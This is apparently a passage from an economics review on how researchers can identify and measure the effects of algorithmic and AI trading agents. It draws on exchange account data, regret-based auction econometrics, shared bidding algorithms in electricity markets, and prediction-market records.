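Even a perfect policy of this kind reveals only the effect of the participants whose behavior it changes. The 94 Canadian accounts did 74% of their trading through limit orders, so they were mostly supplying offers for others to accept. A policy that restrained programs of another type might have had the opposite effect. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Putniņš and Barbara, 2020) used regulatory data that identify traders and found one cluster of algorithmic traders that doubled institutions' trading costs,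 and another that offset much of the increase. Speed didn't distinguish the harmful ones. Any single estimate of the effect of automated trading therefore depends on the mix of algorithms in the market, just as τ_A in the shop's experiment depends on which shopping agents visit.

### What exchange labels add

Message counts for a whole stock can show that trading became cheaper on average, but not which traders paid less. Account identifiers let researchers follow one trader across days and stocks, so the Canadian studies could separate small investors from institutions and small orders from large ones. Malinova and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the New York proxy and got similar results, which gives some support to earlier work that had only the proxy.

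But an identifier in the Canadian data doesn't show what type of trader is using it. It may belong to a client that connects directly to the exchange or to a broker's desk that handles orders for many customers. The researchers knew which identifiers served small investors only because a separate trading venue had restricted some of its orders to those investors. They had to infer the other groups from behavior. They classed an identifier as an institution if it built a net position of more than $25 million in any one stock, but this rule could also capture a program that only routes other people's orders. The message-intensive group may include both firms that trade for themselves and software that carries out a pension fund's decisions.

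| Data | What the analyst can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Message counts per stock | How intensely programs trade, and average trading costs | Which traders are automated, and who pays |
| Masked account identifiers | One account's behavior over time, and costs by group | Who or what makes the decisions |
| Identifiers with a verified customer type | Costs for that type of customer | Whether a customer uses an agent |

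The last row matters most for AI agents. If a small investor lets an agent trade through an ordinary brokerage account, the exchange still records the order as a small investor's. That label is correct about the investor but doesn't show that an agent placed the order.

### What a learning bidder is willing to pay

Auction researchers usually want to know a bidder's value, the most the bidder would pay to win. They observe only bids, so they must assume something about how bidders choose them. They usually assume equilibrium, in which every bidder is already responding as well as possible to the others.

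A wrong assumption about how bidders behave can cost a seller money. Suppose an analyst assumes that every bidder bids half of their value. This is right for a simple auction in which two bidders pay what they bid and their values are equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to some maximum. But if a program with a value of $10 bids 80% of it, or $8, the analyst will double the bid and estimate the value at $16, which is 1.6 times the true figure. If a quarter of bidders are programs like this and the rest are people who do bid half, the analyst's average value is 15% too high. A seller relying on the $16 estimate might set a minimum price of $12 and lose the sale.

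*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) replaces equilibrium with the weaker assumption that bidders learn from experience and end up with low regret. A bidder's regret is the extra profit it would have made by using the best single bid, chosen in hindsight, in every auction. A bidder can have low regret without predicting what its rivals will do or settling on a final strategy.

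The table below shows how the assumption limits a bidder's value, using invented figures for an advertiser that pays for clicks. The platform can calculate the last two rows because it has the rivals' bids.

| Bids over one week | Clicks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The advertiser's actual, varying bids | 100 | $60 |
| A low bid every time | 70 | $39 |
| A high bid every time | 140 | $100 |

If a click is worth v dollars, the advertiser's profit was 100v − 60. With zero regret, this must be at least as large as the profit from the high bid, 140v − 100, so v is at most $1.00. It must also be at least 70v − 39, so v is at least $0.70. If we allow up to $6 of regret, the range widens to between $0.50 and $1.15. The analyst doesn't need to know whether a person or a program chose the bids, as long as the bidder learned reasonably well.

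Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to data from Microsoft's search-advertising auctions. The method suits learning software better than an equilibrium assumption does, but it recovers the value per click that guides the agent's bids, which may differ from what a click is worth to the agent's owner. If an owner tells an agent to win a certain search term at almost any price, the method will produce a high estimate of value per click, regardless of how much a click earns the owner.

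A bidder may also be pursuing someone else's profit. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studies batteries that trade in electricity markets, where several owners may hire the same company to write their offers. If one battery holds back power and the price rises, the company's other customers earn more. The paper finds that 83% of the spillover a shared provider takes into account goes to batteries owned by other firms. A battery that gives up profit to help the others has high regret when measured by its own profit. An analyst who assumed low regret would wrongly infer from its high offers that its costs are high. The analyst needs to know which company runs each bidder's software, which a list of owners doesn't show.

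### AI agents that trade at human speed

The Canadian message-intensive accounts sent about 50 messages for every trade. AI agents don't have to trade like that. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave AI models accounts on Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts on the outcomes of events such as elections. In each trading cycle, an agent could search the web, consult notes from earlier cycles and buy contracts. On Polymarket, it could also search the whole site for promising markets. An agent that reads for a while and then places one order sends no more messages than a person who does the same, so message traffic would not identify it as an AI.

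Prediction markets offer unusually detailed records. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) combines Polymarket's public order book with completed trades, which anyone can read on a blockchain. Each trade shows the wallets involved, but a wallet is only a pseudonym. The paper can measure how much of the market making comes from a few wallets. It can also detect a wallet trading with itself, but this gives only a lower limit on sham trading, because one owner may use several wallets. An estimate of the agent share based on wallets would have the same problem.

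Structural breaks might still reveal when some accounts switch to an agent. If a wallet that traded a few evenings a week begins to trade at all hours and across unrelated subjects, its owner may have handed it to an agent. This method suited German stations because each had a long history and couldn't easily be replaced. But a person who starts using an agent can give it a new wallet, which has no earlier behavior to compare with.

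Similar trades are another possible clue that traders are AI agents, since agents that run on the same model may reach the same conclusions. But people also copy each other. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) studies "smart money" wallets on Polymarket and the traders who copy them. A hundred wallets that buy the same contract within a minute might belong to a hundred agents, one operator, or people who all follow the same successful trader.

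Watching the market as a whole is even less informative. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) shows that the statistics regulators usually monitor, such as volatility and the frequency of large losses, can miss differences between trading behaviors. These statistics ignore the order of returns. Suppose two markets each have ten days of 5% losses in a year. The losses are scattered in one market and consecutive in the other, where programs keep selling as the price falls. Volatility is identical, but the second market is much more dangerous. Statistics that track how long stress lasts can tell the two apart, though panicking people can also cause a long run of losses.

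*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) works in the opposite direction from Nekipelov and colleagues, starting with an objective for each type of simulated trader and using a learning algorithm to find a strategy for it. With enough of these simulations, a researcher could learn which patterns each objective produces and look for them in real data. The paper's pilot uses hourly cryptocurrency prices, which are enough to test whether the approach is workable but not to confirm which real traders are agents.

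Brokerages could do better at identifying AI agents because they know how each customer logs in and whether an order came through an interface meant for software. But comparable published evidence from brokerages is lacking, and an agent that uses its owner's browser would look like the owner to a brokerage too.

A policy that changes only AI agents' behavior would help isolate their effect, but a fee per message would hardly affect an agent that sends one order an hour. An outage at a large AI company might work better. Agents that depend on its model would stop trading for a few hours while people could continue, and researchers could use the change in spreads to estimate how the agents affect other traders' costs. Outages also begin at times that have little to do with any one market. However, many people ask the same company's chatbot for advice before they trade, and if they wait until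 it returns, the outage changes human trading too.
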